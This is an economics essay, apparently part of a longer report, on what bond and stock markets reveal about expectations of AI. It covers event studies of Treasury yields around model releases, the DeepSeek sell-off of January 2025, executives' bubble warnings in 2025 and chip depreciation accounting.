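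The productivity boom of the 1990s is a more realistic comparison than growth of 30%. Klein (2026) notes in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, compared with 1.7% before the boom. From this he argues that real rates in August 2026 were too low for investors to be expecting another sustained boom. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, an extra 1.9 percentage points of growth for eight years would add about 1.5 points to a ten-year yield but only 0.5 points to a 30-year one. Klein's comparison is therefore reasonable for ten-year bonds, while Halperin's doubts about detecting a moderate boom apply well to the 30-year yield. The economic data did not yet show a boom either. An earlier instalment of Klein's series in The Overshoot found productivity growing only slightly faster than its long-run trend.

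Data-centre borrowing also complicates the test, because AI itself causes the borrowing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and that forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so the spending implies that managers expect a great deal from AI. When companies borrow to build data centres, they compete with other borrowers for savings and push yields up. Yields could therefore keep rising because executives believe in AI, even if their lenders expect only to be repaid.

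## Bond yields around thirty AI model releases

Changes in bond yields around AI news are more informative than the level of yields, because many things besides AI affect the level and most of them have no reason to shift on the same dates. Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, therefore ran an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around a given kind of news. They tracked US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

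Long-term Treasury yields fell around the average model release, by more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should instead rise when investors come to expect transformative AI sooner.

Lower yields mean higher prices, so investors were paying more for bonds around the releases. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years drops by ten basis points, its price rises by about 2%. Some summaries get this backwards. MIT Sloan, where Farboodi then worked, published *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, which correctly reports the lower yields but claims that bond prices fell.

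Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders see models early. METR, for instance, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that bettors on a prediction market began to anticipate GPT-5's release about four days ahead. Both leads are shorter than the one in the bond data, although rumours about how good a model will be can circulate for months. Investors can also react slowly. They took a week to sell Nvidia shares after DeepSeek released R1. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use wide windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release.

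### How a forecasting crowd sorted the releases

A new model can be better or worse than expected, so an average over all releases mixes good and bad news about AI progress. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks. More than 1,900 people have answered the question.

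For each release, the economists compared the crowd's median date 15 trading days before with its median date 15 trading days after. They classed the release as good news about the speed of progress if the date had moved earlier, and as bad news if it had moved later. This gave 17 good-news releases and 13 bad-news ones. They then estimated the typical path of yields around the releases in each group.

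Yields fell clearly around the good-news releases. Around the others, they changed less, by amounts that chance could easily produce. In the shorter window, the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward most tended to come with the largest falls in the ten-year TIPS yield. The economists ranked the releases by how far each measure moved and found a correlation of 0.61 between the rankings. In the longer window, the correlation was about 0.22, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small.

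This is the most direct comparison available between a forecasting crowd and a market. It suggests that bond investors respond to the same news as the forecasters, but in a direction the Ramsey rule would not predict. However, the study measures both reactions over the same six weeks, so another event in that time could have caused both.

Farboodi told MIT Sloan in 2025 that short-term yields had hardly changed, which suggested to her that investors expected the effects of AI to arrive in a few years. In the larger sample, however, the good-news releases lowered TIPS yields most at short maturities, which is hard to explain if the releases mainly changed beliefs about the distant future.

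### How easily chance could produce the falls

Wars, inflation reports and bank failures also moved yields in these years, and with only 30 dates, such events could create a false pattern. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to judge how likely a coincidence is.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. It calculates the change in yields around these random dates and repeats the process 5,000 times. If only a few of the 5,000 sets produce a change as extreme as the real one, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that the timing of releases within each year is effectively random, which would be wrong if, say, one laboratory rushed out a model because a rival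 had just released one.

The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the calendar of releases intact, including its clusters. It shifts the history of yields forwards and backwards against the calendar by up to 199 trading days, and checks whether the result at the true alignment is unusual compared with the results at the shifted ones. The test assumes that daily changes in yields behaved in much the same way throughout. This is a strong assumption because some shifts match releases with yields from 2022, when long-term real yields rose by about two percentage points. The test also needs 199 days of data after the last release it uses, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

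Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no connection with yields and the test's assumptions held. The p-values below are corrected for the number of bonds the economists examined, because with many bonds, one is likely to look unusual by chance.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
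| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 good-news | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 bad-news | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is modest. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, and correcting for having tried two windows doubles it to 0.078. The evidence is stronger for the good-news releases, whose p-values after the same correction are 0.014 on the permutation test and 0.06 on the time-shift test.

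Another weakness is that the windows overlap. The 30 longer windows contain 1,830 trading days in total, but the whole period has only about 800. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, and the windows for the three between 12 and 18 November cover almost the same days. To divide the movement on a shared day between releases, the economists assume that releases of the same kind affect yields in the same way and that the effects add up. The permutation test partly allows for the overlap, because the windows around its invented dates overlap too. But the ranking exercise counts three releases in one week as three separate pieces of evidence, so its correlation of 0.61 is probably less certain than it looks.

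Yields fell around good-news releases in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the falls remain after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Central-bank meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions do not explain them either. Leaving out any single date makes little difference, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the falls on good news.

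### Lower growth, or less chance of an extreme outcome

The simplest way to interpret the falls in yields is through the Ramsey rule, which would imply that investors came to expect slower growth, became less certain about growth, or saw less chance of extinction or limitless abundance.

Andrews and Farboodi separate uncertainty from the other two causes by using forward rates, the rates that investors can lock in today for lending between two future dates. Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower distant forward rates more than nearer ones, but the releases lowered forward rates between 10 and 20 years ahead by roughly the same amount, about 0.098 percentage points on average. That points to slower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. If slower growth explains the whole drop, and γ (people's dislike of uneven consumption) is 2, the average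 release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If the chance of an extreme outcome explains it instead, the average release lowered that yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points.

Added up over 30 releases, these changes would have lowered expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally achieve. Alternatively, they would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. A probability cannot go below zero, so unless other news had raised it in the meantime, investors in late 2022 must have put the chance at 2.9% a year or more, or at least 59% over 30 years. Under the same model, that belief would imply a 30-year real yield far above the 1.6% seen at the time.

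A comparison of ordinary Treasuries with inflation-protected ones (TIPS) also suggests that extreme outcomes are not the whole explanation. Neither bond would be worth anything to its owner after such an outcome, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to TIPS around the releases, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

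Andrews and Farboodi have moved away from this simple reading. In the September 2025 version of their paper, they studied 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that investors had mainly revised towards slower growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. The estimates in that version were about twice as large as the later ones, though they came from shorter-dated ordinary Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi had expected yields to move more than usual around releases, in no consistent direction, but the changes were of ordinary size and mostly downward.

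The July 2026 version uses more releases and divides them into good and bad news. It still concludes that investors take transformative AI seriously, but no longer favours the view that investors expect it to slow growth. The new division calls for some caution because the economists introduced it after seeing the first results. In 2025 they had found that forecasts for "weakly general" AI moved earlier around releases, while forecasts on the harder question they now use to sort the releases showed no clear movement on average. The corrected p-values do not account for choices made after seeing earlier results.

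### Safer government debt

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron explain in The Two Cents that good news about AI could make US government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving the government more money to repay its lenders.

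They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would make the outstanding debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, even after allowing for faster growth pushing up real interest rates. The estimate is rough, since the same post elsewhere gives 101 basis points for the same scenario. It also assumes that Congress would not spend the windfall on tax cuts, although it spent the surpluses of the late 1990s that way. Lustig has argued separately that Treasuries are less safe than officials suppose. Lustig (2026) notes in *America's Risky Debt* that the premium investors pay for their safety has shrunk, which leaves more room for good fiscal news to raise their price.

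This explanation is attractive because it needs only a small change in beliefs. Kung, Lustig and Paron report that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. If yields fall by 70 basis points for each 0.1 percentage point rise in expected growth, a typical release would have to raise expected growth by only 0.013 percentage points. Thirty such revisions would add only 0.4 points. Investors could make these revisions without believing in transformative AI, so if this explanation is right, the falls in yields are weak support for the claim in the title of the research that the explanation addresses.

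The fiscal argument explains the drop in ordinary Treasury yields on good news better than it explains the moves in other bonds. Part of the fall it predicts comes from lower expected inflation, which cannot explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell. Corporate bond yields fell too. If the government alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around good-news releases, but Andrews and Farboodi find that if anything it narrowed slightly. They add that this comparison is less reliable because AI news may also affect the safety of companies that borrow heavily to build AI. There was no lasting change in the cost of insuring against a US default. Better public finances may explain part of the fall in yields, but probably not all of it.

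### Wealthy savers and worried workers

Yields could also fall because of who gains from AI. In a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, an AI boom enriches households that save a larger share of their wealth as they grow richer. Their extra savings push interest rates down and help keep share prices high. Everyone's consumption can rise, so the model is compatible with optimism about growth. Rates also fall in Maresca's gloomier 2026 model, where workers who cannot invest in AI buy safe bonds to protect themselves.

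The bond manager PIMCO favours a version of the second idea, arguing that AI makes people less sure of their jobs, so they save more and put the money in safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty lowered yields, but they tested uncertainty about growth in the whole economy. Workers can fear for their own jobs even when they are confident the economy will grow.

All these accounts explain why both TIPS and ordinary Treasury yields fell on good news. Caballero's account also implies that the owners of AI companies should become richer when such news arrives. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares showed a lasting unusual rise around the good-news releases, which counts against Caballero's account. The test is incomplete, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private throughout the period, so gains in their value would not have appeared in listed share prices.

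Farboodi told MIT Sloan in 2025 that the results would fit a story of job losses or one of gains for a small group of investors. She stressed that the study had no specific evidence for either.

### Closed models lower yields and open ones raise them

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, added more open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. His sample contains 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

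From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. With the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the groups is the firmest finding. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

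If the finding holds, it counts against the fiscal explanation, because an open model, like a closed one, should raise productivity and tax revenue, making government debt safer and lowering yields. Explanations based on who gains fit it better. A closed model concentrates profits in one company, whose owners are likely to save much of them, while an open model gives more of the benefit to competitors and customers, who may spend it. Björkegren suggests another possibility, that open models encourage many more firms to invest in AI and that these firms need to borrow.

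He used the same Metaculus question but found no meaningful difference between good news (releases that brought the forecast forward) and bad news (releases that pushed it back). The two studies' results could both hold if good news lowers yields when it comes from a closed model and raises them when it comes from an open one, because the effects would cancel in a mixed sample. His estimates lean that way, but he calls them extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish open models, yields still fell around good news, but the result was statistically weaker.

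The groups also differ in ways other than openness. Open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren checked both factors, along with the models' performance scores, and none explained the groups' different results as well as openness did. But with about two dozen models in each group, an unmeasured factor could still be responsible.

### Why bad news did not raise yields

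Yields did not rise after disappointing news about AI, although they should have if good news lowers them. None of the explanations above accounts for this. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the releases they labelled as bad news were not really bad. A release can push back the forecast date for a system that must also control robots, for instance, and still impress investors in other ways.

They checked this against a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The crowd's probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases, and it also rose around the 13 bad-news releases, by 0.5 points. This supports their suspicion, but nearly all the movement came from 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 forecasters already put the probability above 95%, so later releases could hardly raise it. For most of the sample, the lack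 of a rise on bad news remains unexplained.

### Yields rose between the releases

Yields fell around AI releases but rose overall. PIMCO tracked the real interest rate that investors expected for a five-year period starting five years ahead, and counted 43 days since January 2023 on which a leading laboratory released a significant model. The rate fell by about 100 basis points in total on those days. It rose by about 100 over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days combined. PIMCO does not report how likely such a split is to arise by chance, and because it sells bond funds, it has an interest in concluding that AI is good for bonds.

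Borrowing for data centres probably contributed to the rise. The Dallas Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, cited Wall Street forecasts that the AI industry would issue about $300 billion of highly rated bonds in 2026. It estimated that this could add up to an eighth to the supply of long-term debt that investors already had to absorb from the Treasury. In May, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007. Analysts partly blamed data-centre spending, along with inflation and doubts about central-bank policy, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Long-term yields were again at multiyear highs in September, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). But MSCI, which compiles financial indices, doubts that AI bonds compete with Treasuries as closely as this explanation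 requires, since investors have begun to demand a larger premium over Treasury yields from many of the large cloud companies.

AI can thus lower yields when a laboratory releases a model and raise them when a company borrows to run it. This further weakens the 2023 interest-rate test, because higher expectations of AI may have led some investors to buy bonds, which lowers yields.

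## The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

Good news about AI progress can also lower the price of AI shares. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost more market value than any Wall Street company had ever lost in a day. The Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) puts the loss at $593 billion and the fall in the share price at $24.20, to $118.42. Those prices imply a fall of 17.0%. Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower loss of $589 billion because it uses a fall of 16.86%.

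In late December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose model, and reported that training it had cost less than $6 million. On 20 January it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason step by step. Two days later AI shares rallied after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. By 27 January DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

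Investors mostly sold the companies that supply AI with equipment and power. The chip designer Broadcom fell 17.4%, the data-centre equipment maker Vertiv 29.9%, and the power company Vistra 28.3%. Large buyers of chips fared better. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, while Amazon and Meta rose slightly. The pattern suggests that investors still expected AI to improve, but with fewer chips.

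A sell-off after an AI release is unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that after releases by five leading laboratories, including DeepSeek, the shares most sensitive to AI developments typically beat the least sensitive by 1.7% over five trading days.

### What the cost figure covered

DeepSeek (2024) calculated the cost of V3 as $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of processor time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The processors were H800s, which Nvidia designed with slower connections than its H100s to comply with US export rules. Nearly all of this cost was for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the further training that produced R1.

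A simple check supports DeepSeek's reported training cost, which some people suspected was understated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do this in the reported 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed. If anything, Epoch AI found the run surprisingly expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs and predicted 2.5 million processor hours, close to the reported number. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about another $1 million, and Taboga cites a later peer-reviewed account that puts the main part of that step at $294,000.

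The $5.58 million figure was misleading only as a measure of what it costs to run an AI laboratory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Bank of America also called the figure misleading, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI suggested this on 29 January, but nobody had confirmed it when the sell-off happened.

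A fair comparison is between single training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million processor hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that week that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was therefore several times cheaper to train than comparable American models. The popular claim that V3 had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions compared the cost of one training run with companies' entire budgets.

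R1's price also caused confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost. An investor who assumed that the 27-fold price difference reflected an equal difference in computing would have greatly overestimated how many chips R1 could save. The low price was bad news mainly for OpenAI, whose shares were not publicly traded.

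### Whether cheaper AI needs fewer chips

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success could mean less demand for chips, power and data centres. Outlook Business' *Nvidia's Stock Struggles with DeepSeek's Entry* reports that some commentators instead expected cheaper AI to attract so many new uses that total investment would rise. They based this on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

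Which side is right depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Let c be the computing needed for one piece of work, and suppose that the amount of work people want done is proportional to c^(−ε). Total computing is then proportional to

c × c^(−ε) = c^(1−ε).

If c falls to a tenth of its old level and ε is 0.5, total computing falls by 68%. If ε is 1.5, it more than triples. DeepSeek's report gave investors a good estimate of c, but it contained no information about ε.

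Amodei made a related argument about training in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January. In his illustration, a $10 million model can solve 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model can solve 60%. If a discovery halves these costs, a laboratory could train the better model for $50 million. Amodei expects it to spend the full $100 million anyway and get a still better model, because more capable models are worth so much. This holds only while investors keep providing the money, but the experience of DeepSeek supports it, since the company was one of the world's most efficient laboratories and still wanted more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

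### A break in the cost trend or a point on it

Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. American laboratories had trained similar models roughly a year before V3, and he judged V3 to be enough worse than them to account for another factor of two in cost. A model eight times cheaper would therefore have been normal. If Sonnet cost between $30 million and $50 million, V3 was five to nine times cheaper, which is close to the trend.

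The conclusion that V3 was on schedule depends heavily on Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly improvement. In 2020, his team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, so it would have been well ahead of schedule. But the older estimate ignored better hardware and engineering, and Patel and colleagues also cite a fourfold yearly improvement, so his guess seems reasonable.

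He had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. He sold a competing model and wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China, and many people thought DeepSeek had shown that such controls were useless. But analysts outside the laboratories mostly agreed with him on costs. Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 and attracted little attention.

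Some technical readers were less calm. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) concluded in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that DeepSeek had reached high performance with significantly fewer resources, and asked how many top chips the best models need. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".

Amodei thought the releases were clearly not bad for Nvidia and found the fall in its shares "baffling". Some investors agreed, but for weaker reasons. Daniel Morgan, whose firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres. His forecast turned out better than this argument, since the model behind DeepSeek's phone app ran in data centres.

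### Why prices moved a month late

DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell. The shares rose in the meantime, from about $134 at the start of 2025 to $142.62 on the Friday before the sell-off. This is some evidence against the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that share prices reflect public information.

Technical knowledge may have spread slowly. As soon as DeepSeek's V3 report appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the training cost was by far its most interesting detail, and Patel and colleagues had been writing about DeepSeek for months. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes machine-learning circles reacting to R1 immediately and the wider public reacting a week later. The study is weak evidence that attention caused the sell-off, because its choice of 27 January as the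 public peak was based partly on the sell-off.

The slow spread of information also doesn't fully explain the delay, since a few well-informed funds could have sold Nvidia in December. They had little reason to sell if they agreed with the specialists that V3 was in line with the existing trend. Prices may have moved only when the figure reached people who found it more alarming than the specialists did.

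R1 also showed investors that a rival could copy the newest American technique within months, since OpenAI had announced o1 only in September. It made V3 harder to dismiss as a lucky result. R1 mattered to investors even though Amodei considered it much less innovative than V3, because they care about how long a technical lead lasts as well as who had the best ideas. But R1 cannot explain the exact date of the fall, because AI shares rallied two days after its release.

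The app's popularity matches the timing of the sell-off better. It showed that ordinary users liked the model, which benchmark scores cannot guarantee. But serving millions of new users requires chips, so popularity on its own should have helped Nvidia. It probably mattered mainly because it made investors look at the cost figure.

Other news may have added to the fall. It was earnings season, and Taboga warns against attributing the price changes to DeepSeek alone. Some shares had also risen recently in the Stargate rally, which left them with gains to lose. Oracle, one of the project's backers, dropped 13.8%. However, the S&P 500 lost only 1.5% that day, and the heavy losses were among suppliers of chips, equipment and power, as would be expected if investors feared lower demand for computing.

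The most plausible explanation is that R1 made the earlier cost figure credible and the app brought it to wide attention. The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI in July 2026 offers some support. Investors reacted almost at once, perhaps because they had learned to watch Chinese laboratories. Like R1, K3 was close to the best American models, but Moonshot did not claim to have made it unusually cheaply. Nvidia lost 4.6%, while the rival Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI lost 35.1%. The comparison is only suggestive, because fighting between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares affected prices in the same days.

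### Chip demand over the following year

Demand for chips kept growing. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models were already affecting the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the week of the sell-off, and described H100 prices as soaring in the title of their analysis. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Wachter and Wachter cite forecasts that the five biggest technology companies would roughly double their capex in 2026.

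People also used far more AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Some of this growth must have come from new customers joining OpenRouter, so it overstates the growth in AI use as a whole.

In the same data, the four leading American laboratories eventually lost share to cheap models. Their closed models' share of OpenRouter's traffic slipped only from 64% to 62% over a year, but by July 2026 it had fallen to 23%, although their total use still grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the laboratories probably kept more of their business elsewhere. Investors who expected DeepSeek to hurt some companies were partly right, but the pressure fell on those selling models rather than on Nvidia.

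By 27 January 2026, Nvidia's shares had risen 58% from their level after the sell-off, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This put them about 31% above their price before it. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the reaction to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction". Over this period, the view that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips proved much more accurate than the view that it would reduce demand, and Amodei's view proved more accurate than the share price on the day of the sell-off.

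The sellers may have been rational even though the stock later recovered. Suppose an Nvidia share was worth $155 if demand for chips stayed strong and $30 if efficient models caused a glut. Friday's price then implies a 10% chance of a glut, and Monday's implies 29%. Both prices could have been fair given what investors knew on each day, and even at 29%, a recovery was more likely than a glut.

Investors' worries were reasonable. Nvidia's shares had risen 171% in 2024 and traded at 56 times earnings, so investors were already counting on years of rapid growth. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* asked how Nvidia's valuation could make sense if leading models cost only tens of millions of dollars to train. Aswath Damodaran, a professor known for his work on company valuation, argued that DeepSeek would split AI into a cheap, highly competitive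 market and a premium one. Barchart's *The dean of valuation says Nvidia stock could plunge by 31%* presents his view as a warning that the shares could fall much further.

The evidence available that week probably did not justify tripling the chance of a glut. DeepSeek had published what its cost figure excluded, and outsiders could check that V3 was near the existing trend. R1 also produced its better answers by doing more computing for each question, as Nvidia pointed out in its statement on the day of the sell-off. That gave investors a reason to expect heavier use of chips, although nobody could yet know how much customers would pay for it.

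## The bubble warnings of autumn 2025

By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had more than recovered from the DeepSeek sell-off and had become the first company worth $5 trillion. During that rise, several people who run AI companies said publicly that investors were paying too much. They sounded more cautious than stock investors, whereas insiders in the bond-market comparisons expected more from AI than prices implied.

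### What the executives said

On 14 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. The conversation was on the record, and the company was doing damage control after the launch of GPT-5, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, Roytburg (2025) reports Altman saying that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Altman expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

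By October, *How business leaders can survive a ‘phenomenal’ AI bubble* (Shontell, 2025) described Altman as warning that the bubble was going to pop, which is stronger than what he was quoted as saying at the dinner. There he said that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money", that nobody knew who, and that many others would make a phenomenal amount. In late September he told reporters in Texas that there would be "booms and busts" over the coming decades, which *Sam Altman on AI bubble* (O'Brien, 2025) describes as an attempt to dismiss worries about a bubble. His remarks at the dinner and in Texas are compatible, since both times he expected some investors to lose money and the technology to succeed.

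Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, was more explicit. He said that AI would transform the economy but was also in a bubble, and that many people would lose a lot of money (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief*). He compared the situation with the internet boom. The Nasdaq index fell 77% from its peak in March 2000, yet Amazon and Google became two of the world's largest companies. Many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but their successors used the cable.

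Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a conference in Turin on 3 October that AI was in an "industrial bubble". He compared it with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which produced life-saving drugs but ruined many shareholders (Paoli, *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, 2025). As an example of excess, he cited a team of six people receiving a couple of billion dollars without a product (Free Malaysia Today, *AI in an ‘industrial bubble’ but will benefit society, says Bezos*, 2025).

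Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, Alphabet, thought the boom was partly rational and partly irrational. In the BBC's *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, he said a bursting bubble would hurt every company, "including us". Alphabet's shares had doubled in seven months. In the same interview, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), he expected AI to carry out complex tasks within 12 months.

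The heads of smaller companies mostly complained about start-up valuations. At the Web Summit in Lisbon in November, Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL told CNBC that valuations were "pretty exaggerated here and there" (Newsio, 2025). Hovhannes Avoyan of the photo-editing company Picsart said investors were backing companies with only "noise and vibe revenue", meaning hardly any sales. But Kutylowski also saw strong demand from businesses, although they were struggling to adopt AI (Reporter.gr). Amjad Masad of Replit, which sells AI coding tools, was gloomier about sales. He told CNBC in another interview that early hype had disappointed many users and that many companies were making less money than before (Newsio, 2025).

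Most of these people judged the technology separately from the price of the companies that sell it. Someone can expect fast progress and still think the shares are overpriced, as in the earlier example of a $1.4 trillion company.

The speakers also risked little by giving these warnings. EMSNow's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* notes that Altman gave his warning while OpenAI was negotiating a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion months earlier. The sale went through in October. Bezos and Avoyan criticised start-ups without products or sales, and a large company loses nothing if investors become choosier about small ones. Pichai came closest to speaking against his own interest, although he added that Google was better placed than others to survive a crash. The remarks are therefore reasonable evidence that some start-ups were overpriced, but weak evidence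 about whether Nvidia or Alphabet was.

### How a longer chip life raises profit

Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, criticised the large companies instead, objecting to how they account for chips. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, recording a yearly charge called depreciation.

Suppose a cloud company spends $60 billion on chips that bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. The table shows its reported profit in billions of dollars.

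| | Assumed life of 3 years | Assumed life of 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation, years 1–3 | 20 | 10 |
| Yearly profit, years 1–3 | 10 | 20 |
| Yearly profit, years 4–6 | 30 | 20 |
| Total profit over 6 years | 120 | 120 |

Assuming the longer life doubles early reported profit without bringing in any more cash. If the chips do last six years, the difference reverses later. If they become worthless after three, the company that assumed six must write off the remaining $30 billion, which turns a $20 billion profit in the third year into a $10 billion loss.

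The effect is greatest when spending is growing quickly. If yearly purchases double from $15 billion to $30 billion and then to $60 billion, depreciation in the third year is $35 billion with a three-year life and $17.5 billion with a six-year one. If purchases then stay level for long enough, the yearly charges become equal, because the company with the six-year schedule is depreciating twice as many years of purchases at half the rate.

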